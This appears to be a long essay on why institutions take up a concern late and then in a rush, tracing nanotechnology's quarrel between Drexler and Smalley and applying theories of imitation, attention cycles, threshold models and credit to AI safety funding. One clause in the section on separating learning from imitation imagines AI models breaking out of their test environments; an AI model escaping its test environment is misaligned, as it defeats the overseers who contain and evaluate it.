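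Until the early 1990s, the futurists were the main people using the word "nanotechnology". MIT Technology Review credits the word to Norio Taniguchi, a Japanese researcher who used it in 1974 for very precise machining. Foresight held conferences for a group of mostly engineers, and many news stories were reviews of novels about nanotechnology. The few scientists who had heard of nanotechnology thought it was science fiction.

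Drexler gained some credibility by citing a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman had imagined arranging atoms one by one. Drexler had the idea himself two years before he came across the lecture. The historians McCray, Mody and colleagues write in *Exploring Nanotechnology's Origins, Institutions, and Communities* (2016) that the lecture had been almost forgotten for decades.

Some politicians were more receptive than the scientists. In 1992 Drexler told a congressional subcommittee that molecular manufacturing could replace dirty factories. Al Gore, then a senator, said he could not remember a more interesting panel, according to the newspaper Creative Loafing. But Britain's National Physical Laboratory had already offered funding for nanotechnology in 1987 under a rival definition based on size, which covered making or measuring things between 0.1 and 100 nanometres (billionths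 of a metre). Chemistry unrelated to assemblers could count as nanotechnology under that definition.

During the 1990s, scientists adopted the word "nanotechnology" but not the idea of assemblers. Their most prominent advocate was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, who read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later said the book had got him started in nanotechnology. He gave keynote talks at Foresight conferences in 1995 and 1997. Between the two talks, he won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms.

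Scientists also had a financial reason to want a new field. Medical research was on course for a doubled federal budget, while money for physics, chemistry and engineering was stagnant. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that nanotechnology was a way to get Congress excited about the physical sciences. A physicist told them that researchers who wanted the money had done "a lot of hyping way beyond Drexler". In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme. He quoted Feynman's question about arranging atoms one by one to justify an initial $500 million, according to *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*

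In the third phase, from 2000 to 2005, the futurists lost their place. Public funding for nanotechnology research rose tenfold in both the United States and the European Union, but Foresight received none of the American money. Within months of Clinton's speech, Bill Joy, the co-founder of Sun Microsystems and a speaker at some Foresight events, argued in *Wired* that nanotechnology and other new technologies could wipe out humanity, and that scientists should give up some kinds of research. Researchers had recently seen a public backlash against genetically modified crops in Europe and feared another against nanotechnology. Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist, said that researchers needed to divorce themselves from "the lunatic fringe". In 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel about a swarm of tiny machines that escapes from a laboratory. Its first printing was over 1.5 million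 copies.

The fear briefly gave the futurists an audience. In April 2003 Peterson and the well-known futurist Ray Kurzweil testified at a congressional hearing on nanotechnology's effects on society, and the long-term risks they raised dominated the discussion. But no futurists took part in the initiative's big workshop on the same subject that December. In 2005 Foresight relaunched itself with a mission that played down self-replicating machines.

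Granqvist and Laurila describe the scientists' efforts to separate themselves from the futurists as boundary work, and emphasise that it only partly succeeded. Scientists could get funding without the futurists, but the public still came across futurist ideas in novels. The scientists also kept promising a revolution, so newspaper readers had little way of telling their claims from Drexler's.

### Who was guarding the boundary?

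Grodal (2018), in *Field Expansion and Contraction*, followed five communities over almost the same period: futurists, government officials, scientists, entrepreneurs and companies that provided services to the field. She treats the futurists and officials as the core. At first they welcomed newcomers and a looser definition, because a bigger field could attract more money and attention. The money then drew in the other three groups, and some of them stretched the definition further, so that a company selling stain-resistant trousers could call itself a nanotechnology firm. The core groups saw this as a threat to their identity and their share of the resources, so they narrowed the definition and used it to challenge the newcomers' claims to belong.

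Both studies describe a definition of nanotechnology that widened as people sought money and that some groups later tried to narrow, but they disagree about the scientists' role. Granqvist and Laurila see scientists as the established power that borrowed the futurists' idea and then shut the futurists out. Grodal sees scientists as among the outsiders whom the money attracted, and the futurists as among those who tried to keep outsiders in check.

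Both descriptions can be true. The futurists tried to defend their meaning of "nanotechnology", and in 1998 Peterson complained about "wannabes looking for funding". But she controlled no grants, whereas government officials could decide which definition a grant application had to meet.

The agreement between the studies would be stronger support if unconnected researchers had reached it independently, but the studies cover the same field and their lead researchers had already written together, in *Great Expectations* (Grodal and Granqvist, 2014). In a further study, *How Does a Grand Challenge Become Displaced?*, Grodal and O'Mahony (2017) argue that the futurists' success worked against them, because the methods that persuaded so many groups to support molecular manufacturing also helped to replace it with less ambitious goals.

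Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) thought scientists were almost certainly relabelling existing research as nanotechnology to take advantage of a funding fad, although better instruments had also made new kinds of research possible. One physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that it was nice to have something "so broad that failure is not an option". The United States had about a dozen university centres for nanotechnology in 2000, and within a few years nearly every major university with science departments had a centre or programme. Yet most of the researchers involved still thought of themselves as chemists, physicists or biologists.

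### Drexler against Smalley

In 2001 Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. To control a chemical reaction, he wrote, a machine would need many tiny fingers to hold all the atoms involved. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space, and atoms would stick to them and would not come off. Drexler replied in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) printed it with three further letters.

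Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose existing bonds would hold their atoms in place. He argued that since enzymes and ribosomes control reactions without fingers, an assembler could too.

Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could never make steel, silicon or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. If Drexler meant another chemistry that worked without water, Smalley said, he should explain it.

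Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would keep molecules apart until the right moment and then bring them together, so they would rarely react in the wrong place. Smalley disagreed, writing that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but seldom the one you want, because many atoms have to move along a particular path. He thought very few reactions would work reliably this way.

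This last objection was better than the one about fingers, because it applied to what Drexler was proposing. But it did not justify the word "impossible". Smalley concluded that Drexler, by not providing a working strategy, had implicitly admitted that the idea could not work. Drexler had provided calculations, mostly in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, and was asking for an independent review. Neither man could point to an experiment that settled the matter.

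They also disagreed about what the warning would do to research. Smalley had said earlier that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology, and that the national initiative should go ahead. Drexler wanted more research because he thought the United States and its allies had to develop the technology before someone else abused it. He also thought false reassurance would eventually cause a backlash. By then he was emphasising deliberate misuse, and he said that the factories he proposed would contain no swarms of roaming, self-copying robots.

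Smalley ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had just given a talk to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston and had read the best 30 of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them.

### What the government paid for

Adam Keiper of The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, argued in 2004 that politicians who discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential had Drexler's version in mind and thought they were investing in it. *A Matter of Size*, the National Academy of Sciences' 2006 review of the national initiative, considered molecular manufacturing. According to Drexler's summary, which Keiper thought fair, the reviewers found that the analysis rested on accepted science, but they thought that only experiments could answer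 the important questions and that such experiments deserved support.

About three years later, Keiper wrote that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even for the basic experiments the reviewers had recommended. By 2016 an office in the Department of Energy was promoting manufacturing with atomic precision, according to the Foresight Institute's *A brief history of nanotechnology*. The same article quotes McCray's estimate that the government would have spent close to $25 billion on nanotechnology by the end of that year or soon after.

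The initiative did pay for work on risks, but mostly different ones. Scientists such as the chemist Vicki Colvin drew attention to the possible effects of tiny particles on health and the environment. Deciding which risks count can also be part of boundary work, as the changing meaning of AI safety shows. Physics Today's *The larger world of nano* explains that the initiative funded research on social and ethical questions from the start, partly because a similar programme seemed to have headed off public worries about the Human Genome Project. One such grant paid for the centre in Santa Barbara where McCray and colleagues traced the origins of nanotechnology.

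### Can anyone build an assembler?

Drexler predicted in 1986 that assemblers would exist within 30 years, according to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, but they still do not exist. *Why won't nanotech kill us all?* describes an attempt to place just two carbon atoms on a carbon surface. The attempt stalled around 2010 because the researchers could not get reliable images of diamond surfaces. The author, who corresponded with one of the experimenters, knows of no major attempt since.

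The physicist Richard Jones thinks Drexler drew the wrong lesson from biology. In a comment published by The New Atlantis, he argues that the molecular machines in cells work on quite different principles from cogs and gears, because physics in water is so different at that scale. Cosma Shalizi, who loved *Engines of Creation* when he read it around 1990, had stopped believing its predictions by 2004. In a July 2026 update to *Nanotechnology* (1995), he writes that even people Drexler inspired have ended up with technologies that are wetter and more random than rigid machines. He still thinks the idea was worth pursuing.

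Enthusiasts have not given up. In *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, posted to a futurist mailing list in May, Clark (2026) wrote that a new paper had proved the sceptics wrong about the "sticky fingers" objection. Even if he is right, controlling how a few atoms bond is far from building a machine that copies itself.

### Were the scientists protecting their grants?

In *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding* (2004), Drexler accused a "funding coalition" of widening the word "nanotechnology" to cover almost any work at small scales, then narrowing it to exclude the idea that had made it famous. *The incredible shrinking man* (Regis, 2004), published in *Wired*, similarly described him as a pioneer whom "big science" had pushed aside. The timing gives this account some support. Prominent scientists spoke at Foresight's conferences during the campaign for federal money,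 and their attacks became louder once they had the money and Joy had frightened the public.

The other explanation is that scientists rejected a weak proposal. In the 1980s, when there were hardly any nanotechnology grants to protect, most scientists who had heard of assemblers already thought they were science fiction. Smalley called them a dream in testimony to Congress in 1999, before Joy's article. Jones considers the story of a hijacked programme "hugely misleading at almost every point". He estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States, and said that the quarrel was irrelevant in China, Korea and Japan. Nobody in those countries has built an assembler either, which suggests that American grant politics were not the main obstacle. However, the work may have needed a large coordinated programme, as Drexler maintained, that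 no country paid for.

Technical doubts were reason enough not to give Drexler's proposal a large share of the money. They do not explain why it received nothing even after official reviewers had recommended experiments, or why scientists used the excitement about an idea they did not believe in. The scientists' fear for their funding probably explains more of that. But their motives do not affect whether self-replicating machines can escape and consume the world, and the evidence since 2003 has mostly supported Smalley's conclusion, though not all of his arguments.

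Smalley entered the field of nanotechnology but opposed the concern about its risks, so he only resembles the latecomer with standing in the usual complaint. Drexler lost the funding and the authority to speak for the field, though he kept a good deal of credit. Smalley thanked him in print for *Engines of Creation*, and Granqvist and Laurila say he is widely credited with popularising nanotechnology. But when Clinton announced the funding, he quoted a Feynman lecture that Drexler had helped to make better known.

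## Why do institutions adopt a concern late and then in a rush?

Both nanotechnology and the fear of superhuman AI spent more than a decade on the margins before governments took them up in a hurry. Social scientists have four main explanations for this pattern. Institutions may learn from new evidence, copy other institutions to look legitimate, follow public attention, or act when a sudden event makes action politically possible. For each explanation, the table shows what one would expect if it alone were true.

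| Explanation | What starts the rush | Who moves first | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Better evidence of danger | Those best able to judge the evidence | Support rises and falls with the evidence |
| Imitation | Adoption by respected institutions | Those with a practical reason of their own | Others join whether or not it suits them |
| Competition for attention | A dramatic story, or a lull in other news | Newspapers and politicians | Interest fades even if the danger remains |
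| A political opening | A disaster, an election or a surprise | Officials and campaigners with a plan ready | The chance passes, but new laws and agencies may last |

### How American cities got their civil service

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three processes that make organisations in the same field more alike. In the coercive process, a government or funder that an organisation depends on demands a change. In the mimetic process, managers who are unsure what to do copy an organisation that seems successful. In the normative process, professionals carry the same ideas of good practice from one employer to the next. A university might open an AI safety centre because a grant required it, because a rival had one, or because its new lecturers had all done the same fellowship.

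The best-known test of imitation concerns how American cities hired their staff. In 1900 most cities ran on patronage, so a new mayor could sack the firemen and give their jobs to his supporters. Civil service rules replaced this with examinations and protection against political dismissal. The sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker found that in the early years a city's own circumstances helped to predict whether it adopted the rules, with larger cities and those with a larger middle class tending to adopt them first. Later, these circumstances predicted much less, and Tolbert and Zucker concluded that cities were by then adopting civil service because people had come to expect it of a well-run city.

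When adoption seems only weakly linked to local circumstances, researchers may also have measured the wrong circumstances. *Civil Service Adoption in America* (Anzia and Trounstine 2024) uses records from more than 1,000 municipal governments to study the role of employees, who stood to gain secure jobs and whom earlier studies had mostly ignored. Cities where firefighters had organised early were significantly more likely to adopt civil service in the first decades of the twentieth century. In Salem, Oregon, firefighters dropped leaflets across the whole city in 1932 to promote it. Many other governments probably adopted it after 1939 because Congress required merit-based hiring for staff who handled certain welfare funds. So if twenty universities open AI centres in two years, it is worth finding out which staff wanted them and who paid for them before attributing the centres to fashion.

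### Limited attention and sudden openings

The political economist Anthony Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then dramatic events alarm the public, which is briefly enthusiastic about solving the problem. People then discover what a solution would cost, interest declines, and the issue enters a long aftermath. Downs thought conditions are usually far worse before the public takes an interest than when it does, so the amount of attention is a poor guide to the danger.

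Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The rise and fall of social problems*, attributed the cycle to competition among problems. Newspapers and legislatures have a limited "carrying capacity" for problems, and a problem needs continual drama to keep its place. According to a passage quoted in Hudson's *Celebrity status*, this competition turns a few problems into celebrities, while professionals and activists keep a larger number alive and most stay on the margins.

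Downs based his cycle on impressions, but *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it on the American federal government, using 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. The changes came in bursts. Two-thirds of the environmental changes, for example, fell between 1970 and 1982, and none came before the 1960s. But activity did not return to its old level. In the policy areas where a comparison was possible, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. An agency has staff and clients who will defend it after the public loses interest. Peters and Hogwood acknowledge that reorganising an agency does not always change what it does, so their count measures official attention better than results.

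The political scientist John Kingdon put more weight on timing. In his account, problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop separately, and policy changes when an event briefly brings them together. Campaigners with a plan ready can then get it adopted, while those who start drafting after the event may be too late. Meyer and Imig argue in *Political Opportunity and the Rise and Decline of Interest Group Sectors* that researchers should study all the groups with a common agenda together, because the political environment affects them all. If a political opening explains one group's sudden success, similar groups should have done well at about the same time.

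### Ten funders

Institutions also differ in how many others they want to see act first, and those differences can produce a rush or prevent one. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks and that person joins too. His main example was a crowd that might riot, but he meant the model to apply to any yes-or-no choice that depends on what others do.

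Suppose ten foundations are considering grants for work on a new risk. The boldest will give even if nobody else does, so its threshold is 0. The next needs to see one other foundation give, the next needs two, and so on up to the most cautious, which needs nine. When the boldest makes a grant, the foundation with threshold 1 gives too. Their two grants satisfy the foundation with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have given.

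Now suppose that the foundation with threshold 1 gets a slightly more cautious director, who wants to see two others give first. The boldest foundation makes its grant as before, but the other nine all now need to see at least two grants, so none of them ever gives. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

Let F(n) be the number of foundations with a threshold of n or less. If n foundations have given by the end of one round, F(n) will have given by the end of the next, and the process stops when F(n) = n. In the original group, F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2, F(2) = 3 and so on, so one more foundation gives each round until all ten have. In the altered group, F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1, so the process stops after one foundation has given.

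Two concerns with equally good evidence and almost equally sympathetic funders can therefore have very different outcomes. The success of one doesn't show that it had better arguments or that its funders had more foresight. Granovetter warned against inferring such differences from outcomes. He imagined two crowds that differed by one person, with newspapers reporting a mob of radicals in one square and a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens in the other.

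In the same model, a long wait can end suddenly. Suppose that a year later a worrying experiment lowers every threshold above 0 by one. The two foundations that were waiting for two grants now need only one, so they give, and the rest follow, raising the number of funders from one to ten. The new evidence was modest, but someone who saw only the rush might assume it was overwhelming.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that outcomes are less fragile and more predictable when people are a little erratic. In Granovetter's model, people know their thresholds exactly and will wait indefinitely for enough others to act. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups in which people sometimes act too early, hold back or drop out again, so an occasional mistake can restart a stalled process. At one of the noise levels they used, each of the two foundations waiting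 for a second grant would have about a 12% chance of giving anyway in the next round. But these effects were much stronger in larger groups. An unpopular risk concern may have only a handful of possible funders, so one or two of them could still decide what happens to it.

A grant made privately does nothing to persuade a cautious foundation that will fund a concern only if others do. The unpublished grants in AI safety may therefore have influenced other donors less than their size suggests.

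### Do radicals help moderates raise money?

A cautious funder may also look at who else is campaigning. Radicals who demand far more may make a moderate group seem a safer choice, or they may put the funder off the whole cause. Both are called the radical flank effect, a term the sociologist Herbert Haines introduced in his work on the American civil rights movement.

Haines gathered income figures for seven organisations from 1952 to 1970 and ranked them from moderate to radical. The National Urban League was the most moderate, followed by the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council and Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference. The Congress of Racial Equality and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee were the most radical. The figures covered outside money from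 sources such as individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and the government. If militancy had frightened donors away from the whole movement, the moderates' income should have fallen.

Instead, the moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total rose sharply in the 1960s. After 1965 the two most radical groups' income generally fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money. He also noted that the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 met old demands of the moderate groups and passed during a racial crisis.

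The figures are weaker than that summary suggests. In her review, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), the political scientist Mary Nell Morgan notes that 46% of the income data were estimated or missing. She also found it unclear how Haines had chosen the seven organisations. He credited the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims with doing much to make moderates look acceptable, but the income data include neither group. Donors might also have given more because they had seen police attack peaceful marchers, or because white opinion was changing anyway. These causes are very hard to separate with data from only one movement.

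Experiments can separate them, at least for members of the public. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people in all, one about animal rights and one about the climate. In the animal rights experiment, some people first read about a group that held peaceful marches, and others about one that blocked traffic and poured animal blood and entrails over meat delivery trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group. People who had read about the disruptive group supported the moderate group more. The gain was small in both experiments, about a seventh of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers varied.

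This gain came from radical tactics, not radical aims. A group that wanted to end all human use of animals did not significantly raise support for the moderates unless it also used radical tactics. The group that used them lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. Similarly, Haines's figures show the most radical groups' income falling while the moderates prospered. If the effect is real, the radicals who produce it are unlikely to benefit from it.

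Simpson and colleagues point out that their participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast between them easier to notice. Later work has found less consistent effects. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with invented environmental protests. In Britain, the presence of violent activists raised support for the peaceful ones. In the United States, the main effect was that the violent activists lost support. The paper also cites research in which the Green Party won fewer votes in places near environmental sabotage.

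A study of real news coverage in Germany suggests that any gain may be short-lived. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight news outlets. They examined how coverage of Last Generation, whose members blocked roads, affected attitudes to the more moderate Fridays for Future. After a month with more coverage of Last Generation, articles were friendlier to Fridays for Future than would otherwise be expected. Comments were also friendlier at left-leaning outlets, but more hostile at right-leaning ones. The gains disappeared over longer periods. In comments at left-leaning outlets, coverage of Last Generation eventually helped Fridays for Future less than coverage of Fridays for Future itself did.

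Armed groups seem not to help peaceful campaigns. Chenoweth and Schock, in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, examined 106 mainly peaceful campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to bring down a government or win independence. Campaigns that coincided with an armed struggle were no more likely to succeed, and they tended to attract fewer participants, which was associated with failure. Guerrilla warfare is very different from grant-making, but Chenoweth and Schock also point out that a movement can raise more money without getting any closer to its goals, a criticism that applies directly to Haines.

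Radicals in the AI debate are mostly radical in their aims rather than their tactics. MIRI wants governments to stop work on the most advanced systems, but it argues for this in books and briefings. If the animal rights result carries over, such demands would do little to make moderate safety groups look more reasonable. Open Philanthropy suspected in 2016 that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had the opposite effect and had made researchers wary of the whole subject. No experiment described here tested foundations, so Haines's incomplete accounts are still the most direct evidence of how donors react.

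### AI in 2023

The speed of events in 2023 is consistent with learning, since ChatGPT gave ministers direct experience of what AI could do. So is the order of events, because AI researchers, who could judge the technology best, had begun to take the concern more seriously eight years before governments did. Imitation could explain why 28 countries signed the Bletchley declaration, since signing required little and staying out might have looked careless. But officials in all those countries had also seen the same chatbot at the same time, so learning could have led mostly the same countries to sign.

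Kingdon's account best fits the timing and content together. ChatGPT was the surprise, and donor-funded groups had their proposals ready. But the account is easy to apply afterwards, and it cannot be proved wrong if openings are identified only after someone has used them. Earlier AI surprises, such as DeepMind's victory over a champion Go player in 2016, did not lead any government to call a summit about extinction.

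What happened next looks more like Downs's cycle. In 2025 Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, although AI was becoming more capable and nobody had shown how to control it reliably. A change in political priorities can explain this much better than learning about the danger can. Yet both institutes kept testing models. Peters and Hogwood found the same pattern in other areas of policy, where governments tended to replace or reorganise agencies after interest peaked and seldom left an area without one.

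### The nuclear funders who left

The MacArthur Foundation continued its exit from the nuclear field even after Russia invaded Ukraine. This is compatible with learning, because the foundation had come to doubt that its grants could work. An institution can become more worried about a danger and less confident that its money will help, so a theory of learning has to include both beliefs. MacArthur's reasoning also resembles the stage in Downs's cycle when people discover how hard a problem is to solve, but the foundation reached that stage nearly forty years after the mass protests of the 1980s, which is very slow for a cycle of public attention.

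The invasion was also the kind of event that should create an opportunity, but it did not for MacArthur. Ministers have to answer questions about the news the same day, while a foundation that has already told its grantees when their funding will end can ignore it.

If foundations imitate one another, other donors should follow a large one out. Suppose that all ten foundations from Granovetter's model are giving, and that each will stay only while the number of others giving is at least its threshold. If the foundation with threshold 5 leaves for good, the one with threshold 9 has only eight others left, so it leaves too. The foundations with thresholds 8, 7 and 6 follow in turn, and only the five with the lowest thresholds remain. MacArthur was large enough for its departure to be a fair test of this prediction. Longview Philanthropy, a much smaller donor, did not follow the crowd and responded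 by planning to give more.

### What would separate learning from imitation?

A rush of adoptions, or a wave of support after an eminent scientist speaks out, could happen because institutions are responding to new evidence or because joining has become safer for their reputations. When Hinton left Google and spoke out about AI's risks, a worried official gained both an expert's opinion, which is a kind of evidence, and protection against ridicule. A foundation's stated reasons may not show which explanation is right, since few boards would write that they joined because their rivals had.

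The details of an institution's response help show whether it understood the problem or mainly copied others. An institution that understood the problem will usually adapt its response to its own strengths, as the Hewlett Foundation did when it approached AI through its long experience of cyber policy. A copier is more likely to reproduce a name or an organisation chart, even if it has no use for them. Dates also help. Imitation cannot be the reason if the institution moved before any respected one had. If it moved years after the main evidence appeared but weeks after a rival's announcement, learning from that evidence is a poor explanation.

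It is easiest to tell whether funders follow the evidence or each other when the evidence conflicts with what other funders are doing. That has seldom happened with AI since 2023, because the evidence of dangerous abilities and the number of funders have grown together. If Coefficient Giving cut its AI grants sharply while models kept breaking out of their test environments, the smaller donors would have to decide whether to keep giving.

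## Why do early warners often get little credit, and how much do they deserve?

Once a foundation has decided to support a concern, it still has to choose whom to pay. In *Even When Contrarians Win, They Lose*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that the people who were right first usually lose this contest. He imagines two people at the start of their careers. One takes the standard view of a subject, and the other devotes years to an unpopular view that eventually wins. His argument has five steps:

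1. The unpopular view costs the contrarian some contacts and opportunities, so the cautious person ends up with somewhat better posts and publications.
2. When the view starts to become respectable, the cautious person can switch to it. Ambitious funders also become interested, because they want the prestige of backing a new trend early.
3. These funders have to choose between the two. The contrarian published first and knows the subject better, but the cautious person knows the standard methods, can explain the subject to a standard audience and brings more prestige.
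4. If the cautious person wins the first few contests, the advantage snowballs. Authors cite the papers in the better journals, reporters ring the professor at the better university, and students want to work there.
5. The cautious person's topics and methods come to define the field, so the contrarian's earlier work looks like a lucky guess about something slightly different.

Hanson allows that an unpopular view may do little harm to someone who is very able, adopts it late in life or already has powerful allies. He thinks most celebrated contrarians already had such allies, and exaggerated how weak they had been to make their victory more impressive.

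Hanson's advice depends on whether a person wants credit or influence. Those who want credit should build a conventional career and ignore unpopular ideas without rejecting them in print. When one of those ideas is ready for wider acceptance, they should rename it, vary the methods, grab the first big grants and dismiss the original contrarians as weirdos. Those who want influence can take up the idea early, because influence is easier to get than it seems. Hanson thinks most people prefer credit, which gives them a reason to avoid even sound ideas that are unpopular. An idea's lack of supporters is therefore weaker evidence against it than it looks.

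There is good evidence that early success leads to more success, and some evidence that people give the more famous of two researchers too much credit. The rest of the argument depends mostly on individual cases. Clair Patterson, for example, lost research contracts after he warned about lead, but testing whether early dissenters usually suffer such losses would require comparing many of them with equally able people who kept quiet. Funders also sometimes favour early warners over newcomers, as when the Future of Life Institute gave the largest grant in its 2015 round to Bostrom's centre. Hanson's examples are mixed too, since one of them, Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, won the Turing Award in 1997.

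### Why famous people get more credit

In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton named the Matthew effect after a verse in Matthew's Gospel that promises more to those who already have something. *The Matthew Effect in Science* drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates. They told her that when a famous scientist and an unknown one wrote a paper together, or made the same discovery separately, the famous one got most of the credit. One physicist remembered being irritated, before he was well known, when a famous man got the credit for something the physicist had also worked out. Now famous himself, he suspected he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton trusted this testimony because the laureates were describing an injustice that benefited them.

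Merton's paper became an example of the problem, because he published it under his name alone. *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* repeats his earlier admission that he had used so much of Zuckerman's material that she should have been a co-author. It also describes two genetics papers that Richard Lewontin and Jack Hubby published back to back in 1966. They had shared all the work and taken turns as first author, but scientists cited the paper that listed Lewontin first about 525 times and the one that listed Hubby first about 310 times. The two men blamed the gap on Lewontin's greater fame. That may be right, but Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's gave the results, and the results might have attracted more citations anyway.

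The Matthew effect can help an idea while hurting the person who had it. Merton cited a finding that a chemist reads only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals, so a famous name may draw attention to work that would otherwise be overlooked. The MIT Press Reader's *The Joys and Sorrows of the Matthew Effect* retells how a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected a paper that arrived without its author's name, taking it for the work of a crank. The committee accepted the paper after learning that the author was the eminent physicist Lord Rayleigh.

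*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* acknowledges that some concentration of rewards is reasonable if some researchers are better than others. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) uses records from the main Dutch research funder to separate merit from a lucky start. The funder ranks recent PhDs who apply for a €250,000 early-career grant and funds everyone above a fixed line. Applicants just above and just below the line have almost identical scores, so any large difference in their later careers is probably due to the grant.

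| Later outcome | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

The narrow winners also received about €180,000 more in later grants over eight years, not counting the original €250,000. Bol and colleagues found no sign that the first grant had led them to publish more or get more citations, so better research does not seem to explain their later success. Some of the losers had stopped applying. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, and succeeded as often as the losers who did apply, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant. Discouragement therefore accounts for roughly a third of the gap between the losers' 10% and the winners' 26%.

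The gap between narrow winners and narrow losers may be unusually wide among the Dutch applicants. In other countries' grant programmes, narrow winners seem to have a much smaller advantage, which comes mostly from applying again. The Dutch applicants were also not contrarians, so their careers show only that a head start helps whoever gets it. An early warner who wins the first grant can build on it in the same way.

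### How people accept an idea but reject its source

Social cryptomnesia could deprive an early warner of credit even if no one famous ever took up the issue. Vernet and Butera (2005), in *Women, women's rights and feminist movements*, explain it as a way of avoiding embarrassment. People who come to accept an unpopular group's idea don't want to share the group's bad reputation, so they separate the idea from the group. They can then support women's rights while still looking down on feminists.

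The psychologists Gabriel Mugny and Juan Antonio Pérez demonstrated this in 1989 with three groups of participants. The first group rated five principles: liberty, equality between the sexes, equality between ethnic groups, respect for the environment, and peace. The second rated the same principles with a reminder of who had traditionally fought for each, such as pacifists for peace and anarchists for liberty. The third rated only the campaigners. The principles scored highest on their own and significantly lower with the reminder, and the campaigners scored lowest.

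These results suggest why someone might leave the early warners out of the story. If mentioning pacifists makes peace less popular, a lobbyist trying to interest a minister in AI safety has a reason not to mention the mailing lists. The results don't show that anyone had forgotten where the principles came from, since a person can know that anarchists fought for liberty and still dislike them for wanting to abolish the state.

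People may also change their minds without noticing who changed them. Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016), in *Minority Influence*, describe a 1969 experiment in which groups of six named the colour of blue slides. In some groups, two members were accomplices of the experimenters and always said "green". The other four said "green" 8% of the time, while people in groups without accomplices almost never did. Afterwards, each person took a colour test alone, with shades that changed gradually from blue to green. Those who had heard the accomplices switched to "green" earlier than those who had not. Accomplices who said "green" only two-thirds of the time had almost no effect. This supports Hanson's view that persistent dissenters have more influence than they can see, although a small shift in colour judgement is very different from a change of mind about extinction.

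A tactful reminder can restore some of the credit. In an experiment by Vernet and Butera, women all rated women's rights higher than feminist movements. The researchers told some of them that this gap was a kind of forgetting, and others that it was discrimination. A week later, only the women told about forgetting had become friendlier to feminist movements. In *Conscientization of Social Cryptomnesia Reduces Hostile Sexism and Rejection of Feminists*, Vernet, Vala and colleagues (2009) tested a similar procedure on 93 people, and a mild reminder again worked better. Someone who wants an official to acknowledge Yudkowsky will probably do better by suggesting that the official has forgotten him than by suggesting that the official is prejudiced.

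Lack of credit does not necessarily make campaigners give up. *Influence without credit*, by Butera and colleagues, summarises an experiment by Vernet, Butera and Levine (2009) in which two participants argued about politics with four accomplices of the experimenter. In some sessions the accomplices came round to the participants' view, but the experimenter praised the accomplices for their interesting ideas. The participants then held their views as strongly as before and became keener to prepare for further action. Their views weakened when the experimenter praised the participants for winning the argument, or when the accomplices refused to change their minds. However, the experiment was brief, whereas campaigners may go without credit for twenty years, and even those who stay motivated need an income.

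### Do people resent those who refuse to go along?

Some early warners also refuse to take part in work that their colleagues accept. Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008), in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, tested how people react to such refusals. In one experiment, participants had to pick the most likely burglar from three suspects, and the information pointed to the only black man. They then read a form supposedly filled in by an earlier participant, who had refused to choose because the task was offensive. Participants who had just accused the black suspect liked this person less than someone who had also accused the black suspect. People who had not done the task did not like the person who refused any less.

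Monin and colleagues think the refusal felt like a reproach. In a further experiment, participants' dislike of the refuser was linked to their belief that the refuser would look down on them. The dislike disappeared when participants had first written about a value or quality that made them feel good about themselves.

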